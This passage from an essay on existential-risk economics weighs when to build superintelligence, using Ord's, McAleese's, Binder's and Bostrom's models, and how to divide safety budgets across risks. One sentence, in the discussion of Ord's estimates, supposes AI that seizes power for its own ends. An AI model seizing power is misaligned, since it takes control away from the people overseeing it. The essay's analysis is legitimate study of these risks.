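A society that declines faces *q*. Relying on AI is therefore safer if *a* + (1 − *a*)*rq* is less than *q*. Moving the terms without *a* to the right-hand side gives *a*(1 − *rq*) < *q*(1 − *r*), and so

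*a* < *q*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *rq*)

With *q* at 8 per cent and *r* at 0.1, the numerator is 0.072 and the denominator is 0.992, so relocation lowers the total risk only if *a* is below about 7.3 per cent. When *rq* is small, the denominator is close to 1, and the condition is roughly that AI adds less risk than it removes.

The limit is never higher than *q*, so the one large risk may be much bigger than any of the risks it replaces, but it has to be smaller than all of them combined. If *r* is 1 or more, which can happen when aligned AI spreads new ways of doing harm, no value of *a* is low enough.

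The highest acceptable *a* also depends on the period considered. A background risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. If AI is a step risk, society faces *a* only once, while *q* keeps growing. With *r* still at 0.1, the highest acceptable *a* rises from just under 9 per cent for the century to about 61 per cent for the millennium. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder concludes that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually deploy superintelligence however dangerous it is, because humanity is otherwise certain to die out eventually. Declining forever therefore makes sense only if something other than AI can bring the yearly risk down towards zero. If relying on AI is itself a state risk, *a* also grows with time, and a longer period no longer favours deployment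 so clearly.

### When the gamble will come anyway

Bostrom's 2003 argument starts from the premise that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it sooner or later. Humanity will therefore have to take that risk at some point, but people can still influence whether they take it before or after they face the other dangers.

Bostrom's example is advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive it without a superintelligence's help and then survive superintelligence as well. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help to deal with nanotechnology. Developing nanotechnology first has no similar benefit, because it would not make a superintelligence any better aligned. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as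 possible".

The arithmetic shows how much this premise matters. Keep *q* at 8 per cent and *r* at 0.1, and suppose that the AI risk would be 10 per cent if people took the gamble late, after meeting all the other dangers unaided. Their chance of surviving both stages would be 0.92 × 0.90, or 82.8 per cent. If they took the gamble early, the chance would be (1 − *a*) × 0.992. The two are equal when *a* is about 16.5 per cent. In general, going early is safer if

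early *a* < 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − late *a*) / (1 − *rq*)

If the late risk is zero, this reduces to the condition for a society that can decline, since such a society never has to face the AI risk.

An AI risk of 12 per cent is thus well above the 7.3 per cent limit for a society that can decline to build superintelligence, but acceptable to one that would otherwise have to face a 10 per cent risk later. People who agree on all these probabilities can still disagree about what to do if they disagree about whether anyone can stop superintelligence.

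The values of *r* from the invented example earlier, in which *q* was 10 per cent, give lower limits on the early AI risk as AI becomes less helpful:

| Situation | *r* | Highest acceptable *a* if society can decline | Highest acceptable early *a* if it must face 10 per cent later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence acts throughout the century | 0.35 | 6.7% | 16.1% |
| Superintelligence arrives after a fifth of the danger has passed | 0.44 | 5.9% | 15.3% |
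| AI gives advice only | 0.80 | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| Nobody can stop rivals' unguarded superintelligences | 0.91 | 1.0% | 10.9% |

When AI helps very little, there is almost no reason to accept extra AI risk to start early. Even in the best case in the table, the AI risk from starting early can be only about six percentage points higher than the risk from starting late. The case for haste therefore fails if a few more years of safety work would lower the AI risk by more than six points.

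The comparison also assumes that all of *q* falls before the late date. If the choice is between building superintelligence in 2030 and in 2035, waiting exposes humanity to only five more years of the other dangers, so building it early avoids far less risk.

### Bostrom's later view of haste

Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), with more attention to what people could do with extra time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) draws on the book for two ideas. The first is that superintelligence should arrive before other dangerous technologies. The second is Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. A government could follow this principle by delaying the riskiest biotechnology while funding vaccines and AI safety research.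 This would let superintelligence come first without leaving alignment researchers less time, but it requires countries to cooperate.

The book is also much less favourable to building AI sooner. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom thinks faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad, partly because it would make machine intelligence arrive sooner. Plentiful hardware would also let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built, and would give small and careless projects a better chance. According to the notes, Bostrom judges the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI.

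The notes also give an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who argues that the other risks are larger than Bostrom thinks. Astronomers can see around 10²² stars but no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. According to the Great Filter argument, some step between a lifeless planet and a visible civilisation must therefore be extremely hard to pass. If that step is still ahead of humanity, it is probably not a superintelligence that takes over and colonises the galaxy, because that would be as visible as a spreading civilisation. Something else must be stopping civilisations, and may well do so before they build superintelligence. On that view, *q* is far higher than the usual list of dangers suggests, and waiting is correspondingly worse.

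One commenter replied that an AI could destroy its makers without settling the universe. Another thought the known risks are nowhere near deadly enough to explain much of the filter, which makes it more likely that the hard step is in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. The objection is some reason to allow for unknown dangers, but it can't be used to set a value for *q*.

### Ord's estimates

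These comparisons have often started from Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* (2020) because they cover the whole range of dangers in one list. The figures are Ord's personal estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years. McAleese uses them and sorts the dangers into state and step risks.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Step |
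| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Step |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 | Step |
| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 | Step |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | State |
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | State |

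Engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories make up nearly all the risk outside AI, and together they come to about 8 per cent if they are independent. With these figures, treating Ord's 10 per cent for AI as though it were *a* and taking *r* as 0.1, the two conditions lead to opposite conclusions. A society that can decline the risk should do so, because 10 per cent is above the limit of 7.3 per cent, but one that faces the same 10 per cent whenever it acts should go early, because 10 per cent is below the limit of 16.5 per cent.

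Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Scaling the three main non-AI risks together across that range moves *q* from about 3 to about 24 per cent, and the limit for declining from about 2.6 to about 22 per cent. The AI estimate could be anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent, so the figures are compatible with either decision.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 forum post by MichaelA, suggests that even a factor of three may understate the uncertainty, and that people may not know the right order of magnitude for some of these risks. MichaelA also finds it unclear what the AI figure covers. It might include only AI that seizes power for its own ends, or it might also include AI that tries to help and makes a fatal mistake, or AI that faithfully serves a tyrant. An AI that serves a tyrant need not be untrustworthy, so part of the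 10 per cent may belong in *q*. Ord's "other risks of human origin" is also a mixture, which groups dystopias and nanotechnology with aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments.

### McAleese's model of delay

McAleese compares the benefits and harms of delaying superintelligence by a year to find out whether humanity should want it sooner or later. The benefit is another year of alignment research. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that this chance falls by about one percentage point a year. At that rate, alignment would take about fifty years to solve.

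Both numbers are rough. Ord's 10 per cent already allows for a lot of future safety work, so McAleese reasoned that the risk in 2022 must have been higher. It might have been 90 per cent or more with no safety work, but some had been done, so McAleese settled on 50. The steady decline in risk is also a guess. Researchers may solve the easy problems first and then slow down. But the field is growing, and experiments become more relevant as researchers study systems more like the first superintelligence.

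Each year of delay adds another year of exposure to the other existential risks. For state risks, the added risk is tiny. Ord's figures for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural hazards add up to about 0.3 per cent a century, or 0.003 per cent a year. A year's delay therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese concludes that if state risks were the only alternative, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much danger. A thousand years at this rate would add about 3 percentage points of risk, as much as three years' progress on alignment would remove.

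Step risks make the answer much less clear. McAleese compares the 8 per cent risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies with the 10 per cent risk from AI and finds them nearly equal. Humanity would face one large step risk if superintelligence came first and could deal with the others, but would face several before AI if superintelligence came last. On these totals, the benefit of developing superintelligence first is about as large as the AI risk itself.

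The risk added by a year's delay depends on when the other technologies arrive, so the decision may not be close even though the totals are similar. If the 8 per cent were spread evenly over a century, a year's delay would add only 0.08 percentage points, about a twelfth of the assumed gain from alignment research. Delay could add much more risk if the dangerous technologies arrived close together. Suppose that all of them would appear in the same five years, and that humanity could build superintelligence just before or just after. Waiting would lower the AI risk by 5 points but expose people to 8 points of other risk, most of which aligned AI could have prevented. If few of these technologies appeared in those five years, waiting would clearly be better.

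McAleese concludes that another year of delay might still reduce total existential risk, since AI is probably the riskiest single step, but that waiting for centuries would be unwise. Bringing superintelligence forward so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies could easily backfire, because it would leave less time for alignment. McAleese prefers actions that help whether AI should be delayed or sped up. These include safety research and reducing the other risks, which would also make it safer to wait. They also include keeping the peace, since war could set off a technological race.

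The inputs are now old, since McAleese wrote when GPT-3 was a natural example of recent AI. On the model's straight line, the risk from a superintelligence built in 2026 would be 46 per cent. Some of the evidence about pandemics is newer. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic to rise fivefold once AI reached a certain level, which it has since reached. Their forecast did not concern existential catastrophes, so it does not justify multiplying Ord's 1 in 30 by five. But it suggests that *q* can change considerably within a few years, and that AI may be the cause.

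In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July, Ord says that transformative AI is likely a decade away, but argues for keeping a broad range of dates in mind. On McAleese's line, the risk would be about 36 per cent by then.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Binder's model gives a more general rule for when to launch. Humanity should wait as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk lowers the chance of surviving the year. It should launch when the two proportions are equal.

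Reducing AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of success by a larger proportion when the AI risk is high. In McAleese's model, the first year of waiting lowers the AI risk from 50 to 49 per cent, which raises the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent, a gain of one fiftieth. Waiting is therefore better unless the background risk reaches about 2 per cent a year. Once the AI risk has fallen to 10 per cent, a further one-point reduction raises the chance of success by only about one ninetieth, so a background risk of 1.1 per cent a year is enough to justify launching. Both thresholds are far above the 0.08 per cent a year that Ord's step risks would average.

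McAleese models alignment as improving at a constant rate until it is solved. In Binder's example, the AI risk instead shrinks by a tenth of its current size each year, so progress slows as the risk falls. With a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should launch when the AI risk is down to about 1 per cent, because another year of work would then remove about a tenth of a percentage point, which only offsets the background risk of waiting that year. If the background risk were 1 per cent a year, humanity should launch when the AI risk is about 9 per cent.

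Binder argues that because a threatened government will accept larger gambles, publishing a better safety technique might increase the danger to everyone. Suppose such a government would launch at a risk of 9 per cent, humanity as a whole should wait for 1 per cent, and the risk today is 12 per cent. A new technique that lowers the risk to 8 per cent could then persuade the government to launch when it would otherwise have kept waiting.

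### Bostrom's 2026 work on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the interests of people alive now. The main difference is that the harm from waiting comes mostly from deaths from ageing and disease. An average remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5 per cent a year, which is 25 times the background risk in Binder's example. If safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, then under Bostrom's basic formula the best time to launch is when the risk is down to about 19 per cent, compared with Binder's 1 per cent. That means waiting a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, or about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent.

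Nearly all of the gap between 1 and 19 per cent comes from counting ordinary deaths, which do not belong in *q*. Bostrom explains in a note introducing the online version that the original plan was also to work out the timing that minimises existential risk, and that this analysis "might never get done". We therefore cannot tell from the 2026 paper whether Bostrom would still defend the 2003 conclusion about total risk.

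Some of its findings about delay are still useful. An early launch makes sense when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The longest delays make sense when progress is moderate and the starting risk is high. Bostrom also distinguishes the time it takes to develop a capable system from any pause before its full deployment. Safety research should progress fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. Progress slows after they make the easier discoveries, perhaps within a year or so. Bostrom's summary of the resulting policy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing the system quickly and then taking longer to deploy it fully.

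If Bostrom is right about this, McAleese's steady rate of one point a year is misleading. Several years of waiting before anyone has a capable system could be worth less than a few months with the finished one. It would be more useful to ask how to make sure the final pause happens. A leading developer could pause without anyone's permission, but only while its lead lasted, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months.

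Bostrom also considers using safety tests to decide when to launch. Launching after good results and waiting after bad ones can work better than a fixed launch date, which ignores what people learn along the way. The tests in this part of the paper can identify a terrible system, but they usually cannot tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The limits of 7.3 and 16.5 per cent would be very hard to apply with such crude tests, since a government might know that its AI was not obviously terrible but not whether its risk was above or below the limit.

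Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including work moving to secret or military programmes and an enforcement system growing into a tyranny. If hardware keeps improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends. Each of these raises either the late AI risk or the other risks in the meantime. With *q* at 8 per cent and *r* at 0.1, a pause that raised the late risk from 10 to 15 per cent would raise the highest acceptable early risk from 16.5 to about 21 per cent.

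### Whether faster technology is safer

Technology in general changes the background risk, which the discussion so far has held fixed while people decide about AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a world in which the yearly chance of catastrophe depends on the current level of technology. The risk accumulated at each level is the yearly risk multiplied by the time humanity spends there. If all technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at every level and accumulates half the risk.

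Permanently freezing technology at today's level would keep the yearly risk at today's level too, which would eventually lead to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

The argument works for state risks, but for step risks, speed may make no difference. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of ending the world, running the experiments closer together does not change the chance of surviving them all. To allow for other cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Because faster progress also shortens the time spent at each level of technology, total risk is proportional to speed raised to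 the power ζ − 1. Going faster therefore reduces total risk if ζ is below 1, has no effect if ζ is exactly 1, and increases it if ζ is above 1.

Haste appears to increase the risk from AI, at least on McAleese's assumptions, because taking the same step a year earlier makes it one percentage point more dangerous. The favourable result for state risks also depends on speeding up every relevant technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which only the risky technology accelerates while protective measures improve at a fixed pace, which can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Racing to build superintelligence while alignment research continues at its old pace would be closer to that example than to balanced growth.

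Trammell and Aschenbrenner's strongest reason for optimism about growth is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. This assumes governments respond well to danger. They acknowledge that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal.

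### Whether anyone can decline

The difference between a limit of 7.3 per cent and one of 16.5 per cent depends on Bostrom's premise that somebody will build superintelligence eventually. The main evidence for this premise is competition between states. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, starts from a standard result in investment theory that great uncertainty about a project is a reason to wait. The United States and China are instead speeding up their spending on AI while acknowledging that misaligned AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this with a race model in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

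Ord is more hopeful, arguing in the July 2026 interview that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible. Even supporters of a ban may not want to give up superintelligence forever. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses would work on the problem. Humanity would still take the gamble under that plan, but with a much lower late risk. If the late risk fell to 1 per cent, the highest acceptable early risk would be about 8 per cent, hardly more than for a society that never has to take the gamble.

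The premise can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two governments both put the AI risk at 12 per cent today and 10 per cent later, and each expects the other to build superintelligence regardless. Each then has reason to go ahead now, even if neither would have started without the other. If both trusted a treaty, they could apply the lower limit, and both should decline to build because 12 per cent exceeds it.

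## What concentrated effort buys

A government with a limited budget for reducing existential risk must decide how much to spend on each danger. The best split is hard to work out because humanity's chance of surviving every danger is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Work on pandemics, for example, is worth less if a nuclear war is likely to kill everyone anyway.

### Dividing a budget between separate risks

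Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, derive the best split for risks that are independent of one another. In their model, each risk has a baseline chance of survival, *s*, and a responsiveness to money, *b*. Spending an amount *v* on a risk raises the chance of surviving it to *s* + *bv*, and the government wants the largest possible product:

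(*s*₁ + *b*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *b*₂*v*₂) × … × (*s*ₙ + *b*ₙ*v*ₙ)

A small payment *v* multiplies the product by 1 + *bv*/*s*. The first money should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio of *s* to *b*, which is low when survival is unlikely or when money greatly improves the chance of it. As the government spends on this risk, *s* rises and so does the ratio. Once it equals the next-lowest ratio, the government should split further money equally between the two risks. It should add other risks in the same way until the budget runs out, which leaves nothing for a risk whose ratio starts too high.

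The rule can favour a project that looks much worse. Elga and colleagues imagine two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving and another that it has a 40 per cent chance of surviving. One project would raise the 4 per cent to 9, and another would raise the 40 per cent to 80. The second adds eight times as many percentage points but only doubles the chance of surviving both catastrophes, from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent. The first raises that chance to 3.6 per cent.

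Few people think the real dangers are nearly that deadly. In a discussion of the paper on the EA Forum, Elga compared two risks that humanity has a 90 and a 99 per cent chance of surviving. Raising the 90 per cent slightly does 10 per cent more for overall survival than raising the 99 per cent by the same amount. If the lower figure were 80 per cent, it would do about 24 per cent more. Elga agreed with a commenter that the effect matters very little when every risk is close to zero, and noted that Ord makes the same point in an appendix to *The Precipice*. With risks of the size that Ord estimates, a government can largely ignore how large each risk already is and fund whatever removes the most risk per dollar.

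In this model, the best choice is often to spend the whole budget on one risk. Suppose there are two risks, each with a 98 per cent chance of survival, and the budget could raise the first chance to 99 per cent or the second to 98.5. Dividing each chance by the percentage points the budget would add gives ratios of 98 and 196, and money goes to the risk with the lower ratio. Spending the entire budget on the first risk raises its ratio only to 99, so the second gets nothing. A society can therefore concentrate its effort without shifting any risk onto AI. This result assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first, which Elga and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in most cases.

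### How people divide the money

In the same paper's first experiment, 783 Americans each played the director of an organisation with a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three risks. They knew how likely each disaster was and how far the full budget would reduce that likelihood. They spread the money more evenly than they should have. Elga and colleagues measured the spread by its entropy, which is zero if all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 if each gets a third. The best splits averaged 0.83, and the participants' splits averaged 1.03. Participants gave more to the risks that money would reduce more, but they paid too little attention to a low chance of survival.

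A second experiment, which brought the total to 2,072 participants, tested whether a clearer presentation would help. One group saw the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances of suffering it. Another also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance, which spared them most of the calculation. Neither group did any better. The extra figure seems to have confused people, since 59 per cent of those who saw it failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other versions.

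These results give some reason to distrust the feeling that spreading money around must be prudent. They are only weak evidence that real funders spread it too thinly, because the participants were members of the public and many of the hypothetical disasters were far more likely than anything on Ord's list. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk it would leave. That would also be a good way to present the choice about relying on AI, since officials would not have to intuitively compare one large danger with many small ones.

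### Merging the risks

Concentrating existential risks into AI alignment means that one piece of work can reduce several dangers at once, whereas a government that just chooses one risk to work on leaves the others as they were.

In a hypothetical example, a society faces ten independent risks of 2 per cent each, 18.3 per cent in total, and has one budget for all of them. Each additional unit of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so risk falls exponentially with spending. Spending the full budget on one risk would multiply it by e⁻³, or about a twentieth, lowering it from 2 to about 0.1 per cent. Spending a tenth of the budget on it would multiply it by e⁻⁰·³, or about 0.74, lowering it from 2 to 1.48 per cent.

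| How the society uses its budget | Total risk left |
|---|---|
| It spends nothing | 18.3% |
| It spends everything on one of the ten risks | 16.7% |
| It spends a tenth on each risk | 13.9% |
| It merges the risks into one of 18.3 per cent, which responds as well as each did before | 0.9% |
| It merges them, but the merged risk is ten times less responsive | 13.6% |

If the risks are separate, it is best to split the money evenly among them, because the first dollars spent on each do the most good. Merging the risks does far better than any split. It also raises tractability, as defined earlier. Spending 1 per cent more would remove about 3 per cent of the remaining risk if the risks were merged, but only about 0.3 per cent of the remaining total if they were separate.

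Almost all of this advantage comes from assuming that the merged risk responds to safety work as well as each small one did. On that assumption, merging would be worthwhile even if it made catastrophe certain without safety work, because the budget would still bring the risk down from 100 to 5 per cent. It is hard to believe that the sum which removes most of a 2 per cent risk would also remove most of a 100 per cent risk. If making one AI trustworthy enough for ten uses takes ten times as much work as dealing with one of the old dangers, almost none of the advantage remains, and at about eleven times as much work, merging does harm.

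Some of the merged risk may also be impossible to remove by spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a formula with the same exponential decline, but the risk falls towards a floor instead of towards zero:

risk left = starting risk × (fixed share + removable share × e^(−effort))

In the main version of the model, half of the risk cannot be removed. The same budget would then reduce the merged risk in the example only to 9.6 per cent, and no amount of money could reduce it below about 9.1 per cent. If four fifths could not be removed, the budget would leave a risk of 14.8 per cent, and the society would have done better to keep its ten separate risks. Jones considers removable shares from none of the risk to all of it, which fairly reflects how little anyone knows about the true share.

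### A problem of unknown difficulty

So far we have assumed that every dollar removes a little risk, but research does not always work like that. A method for detecting deception in AI may be useless until somebody makes it reliable. Owen Cotton-Barratt models such cases in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In his model, people solve a problem completely once their total effort reaches a threshold, and not at all before then. Nobody knows the threshold, even to within a factor of ten.

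Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every order of magnitude in the plausible range as equally likely. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

For a problem that might cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion to solve, the chance of having solved it is 25 per cent after spending $10 million, 50 per cent after $100 million and 75 per cent after $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points. The first 25 points cost $9 million beyond the minimum, but going from 50 to 75 per cent costs another $900 million.

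Applying this to the ten risks makes merging much less effective. With a budget of $1 billion, the society can spend $100 million on each risk and has an even chance of eliminating each one, which leaves an average of 1 per cent from each, or 9.6 per cent in total. If it merges the risks into one equally difficult problem, it has a 75 per cent chance of solving it, and the average remaining risk is 4.6 per cent. Merging therefore halves the remaining risk, whereas in the exponential case it cut the risk to a fifteenth. If the merged problem is ten times harder, so that it might cost between $10 million and $100 billion, 9.1 per cent remains and merging has hardly any advantage. If it is a hundred times harder, 13.7 per cent remains.

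The separate problems have two other advantages that these totals leave out. If one of them turns out to cost only $5 million, the society can spend the other $95 million on the rest. The chance of solving none of the ten is also less than one in a thousand, whereas with a single problem ten times harder, there is an even chance that the whole billion achieves nothing.

Doubling the budget for the merged problem may not help either. If the true cost is $5 billion, the second billion is wasted along with the first, and if it is $300 million, the society has already solved the problem. The extra money makes a difference only if the true cost lies between $1 billion and $2 billion, and in a range from $1 million to $10 billion the chance of that was 7.5 per cent at the outset.

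The formula also assumes that the problem has a solution. Cotton-Barratt told a commenter that if it might not, one should multiply the value of the work by the probability that it does. Failure should then lower that probability. Suppose people are 80 per cent sure that a problem is soluble, and that $1 billion of work has a 25 per cent chance of failing even if it is. If they spend the $1 billion without success, they should then be only 50 per cent sure. A society with several problems could move its money to another one, but a society that has concentrated its other risks into this problem may have nowhere else to spend it.

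Knowing more about the work can raise or lower estimates of what a given budget can achieve. If a task includes a long routine part, such as testing every AI system that a government uses, a small budget won't be enough. If there is a slow method that is sure to work, enough money guarantees success, and the only doubt is whether someone can find a cheaper method.

### Fields made up of many problems

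Research fields usually contain many problems, which makes their returns steadier. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that each doubling of a field's resources then tends to produce about the same benefit. If the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, roughly as many will cost $1 million to $10 million as $10 million to $100 million. If the harder ones are no more valuable on average, solving the second group produces about the same benefit as solving the first but costs ten times as much. The pattern is similar whether researchers choose the best-value problems first, start with the easiest or work on all the problems at once.

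According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, treats the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, so doubling the spending in a field halves the value of the next dollar. In 2021 it assumed that returns diminish more slowly for the charities recommended by GiveWell, where doubling the money lowers the value of the next dollar by only about 23 per cent.

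Logarithmic returns limit what donors gain by moving their money to AI as existential risk concentrates there. If risk from ten fields moves into one and makes progress there worth ten times as much, donors should give that field ten times the money. After that, the next dollar achieves no more than it did in each of the ten old fields. The gain comes from the money donors have already moved.

Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than the next biggest, because progress there would come in a sudden jump. This is a problem for the argument for concentration. If trustworthy AI depends on one great discovery, it could serve every use, but spending on it is a gamble because the amount needed is unknown. If trustworthy AI depends on hundreds of smaller results instead, the returns are dependable, but each result protects against less.

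### How many people can work on one problem

Concentrated effort also needs a problem that many people can work on at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A country that doubles its workers and factories can make at least twice as much, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced hardly more than one. A robot factory today could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before moving on to the next.

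Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer: researchers and equipment, or the technology for dividing up the work and combining the results. AI research is held back in particular by experimental steps that have to wait for earlier ones and by the need for researchers to avoid repeating one another's work. Both constraints apply to safety research. If a team needs to watch an AI system for six months to see whether it stays honest, hiring a second team will not shorten the wait to three months.

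A ceiling like this matters most when the budget is concentrated. In the exponential example, if the merged problem could absorb only three tenths of the money, the risk would be 7.4 per cent instead of 0.9. If it could absorb only a tenth, the risk would be 13.6 per cent, about the same as for the ten separate risks, each of which could absorb its own tenth.

AI systems that do research could raise the limit on what concentrated effort can achieve. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share their code and results. He expects that they may be much easier to coordinate than people. But copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually make teams of AIs more varied than human teams,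 but today's copies are much less varied. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* warns that people might not give even safe AI researchers enough time, computing power, money or staff, and concludes that restraint in building more capable AI would remain extremely important.

Nate Soares is more pessimistic about late effort in *A note about differential technological development*. He argues that bringing a lot of talent and money into alignment once dangerous AI is close would work only if the research needed little serial labour, meaning thought that has to happen in sequence. He compares the task to arriving at general relativity. If every promising approach takes fifteen years, starting a hundred of them at once makes it likelier that one will succeed, but still produces no result for fifteen years.

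Soares's view conflicts with Bostrom's expectation that safety research will go fastest just after a capable system exists. A society could save much of its money until then if Bostrom is right, but if Soares is right, a dollar spent now is worth many spent in the final year. A sensible budget would allow for both possibilities by funding slow theoretical work early and keeping a reserve for experiments on the finished system.

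### What a reduction in risk is worth

Whether effort reduces a risk is a separate question from how much good reducing it does. Jones's model multiplies the effectiveness of spending, the only term that concerns tractability, by the size of the risk and the value of the lives at stake. In a rough calculation, Jones assumes that 1 per cent more spending would lower the risk by 0.01 per cent of its size, that the risk is 1 per cent, and that a person's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying these numbers suggests spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk, even with no weight on future generations.

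In the simple model described earlier, in which the risk is the same every century, Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* proves that cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* centuries of value, whatever the size of the risk. If the risk is 20 per cent, a cut of one tenth adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving the century. Survival is worth five centuries on average, counting this one, so those 2 points are worth a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2 per cent, the same cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the result is again a tenth. A higher risk makes the cut larger but the expected future shorter, and the two effects cancel.

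The result changes if the danger ends. With a risk of *h* a century for *N* centuries, followed by a safe period worth *S* centuries, a cut of *f* in this century's risk is worth

*f*[1 − (1 − *h*)ᴺ] + *f h*(1 − *h*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*

The second term is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by its value. Thorstad's figures for a one-tenth cut when the present risk is 20 per cent a century, in centuries of value, show how much depends on the length of the perilous period and on the risk that follows it:

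| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

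In the exponential example, the same budget removed 95 per cent of the risk when it was merged and 24 per cent when it was separate. If risk stays constant for ever, those reductions are worth 0.95 and 0.24 of a century. If it falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, they are worth about 174 and 44 centuries. In both cases, merging makes the budget just under four times as valuable. The fall in risk after a time of perils makes the work more than 180 times as valuable, but doesn't make it easier.

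A trustworthy AI might also keep protecting people, which would reduce the risk in every later century as well as this one. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20 per cent a century, cutting it by nine tenths in every century adds 45 centuries of value to the expected future, while the same cut in this century alone adds 0.9. This assumes that the AI itself adds no risk. If relying on it brought a 5 per cent risk every century, the total risk would be about 6.9 per cent a century instead of 2, and the expected future would be worth about 13 centuries instead of 49. That is still more than the 4 centuries expected without the AI's help.

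### Whether the danger will end

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough or soon enough. People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will presumably be even more powerful. Anyone who expects safety soon therefore has to explain what will bring it about.

Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, becoming more patient and united. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so a single world government would care about at most twenty times as many people as those countries' governments do now. That increase is far too small to explain the fall in risk that the hypothesis requires.

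Economic growth is a better candidate, and Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, a forerunner of the one with Trammell, one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. That model treats consumption as the source of the risk, but the dangers that worry people most come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a machine that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Countries may also leave others to pay for protection that benefits the whole world.

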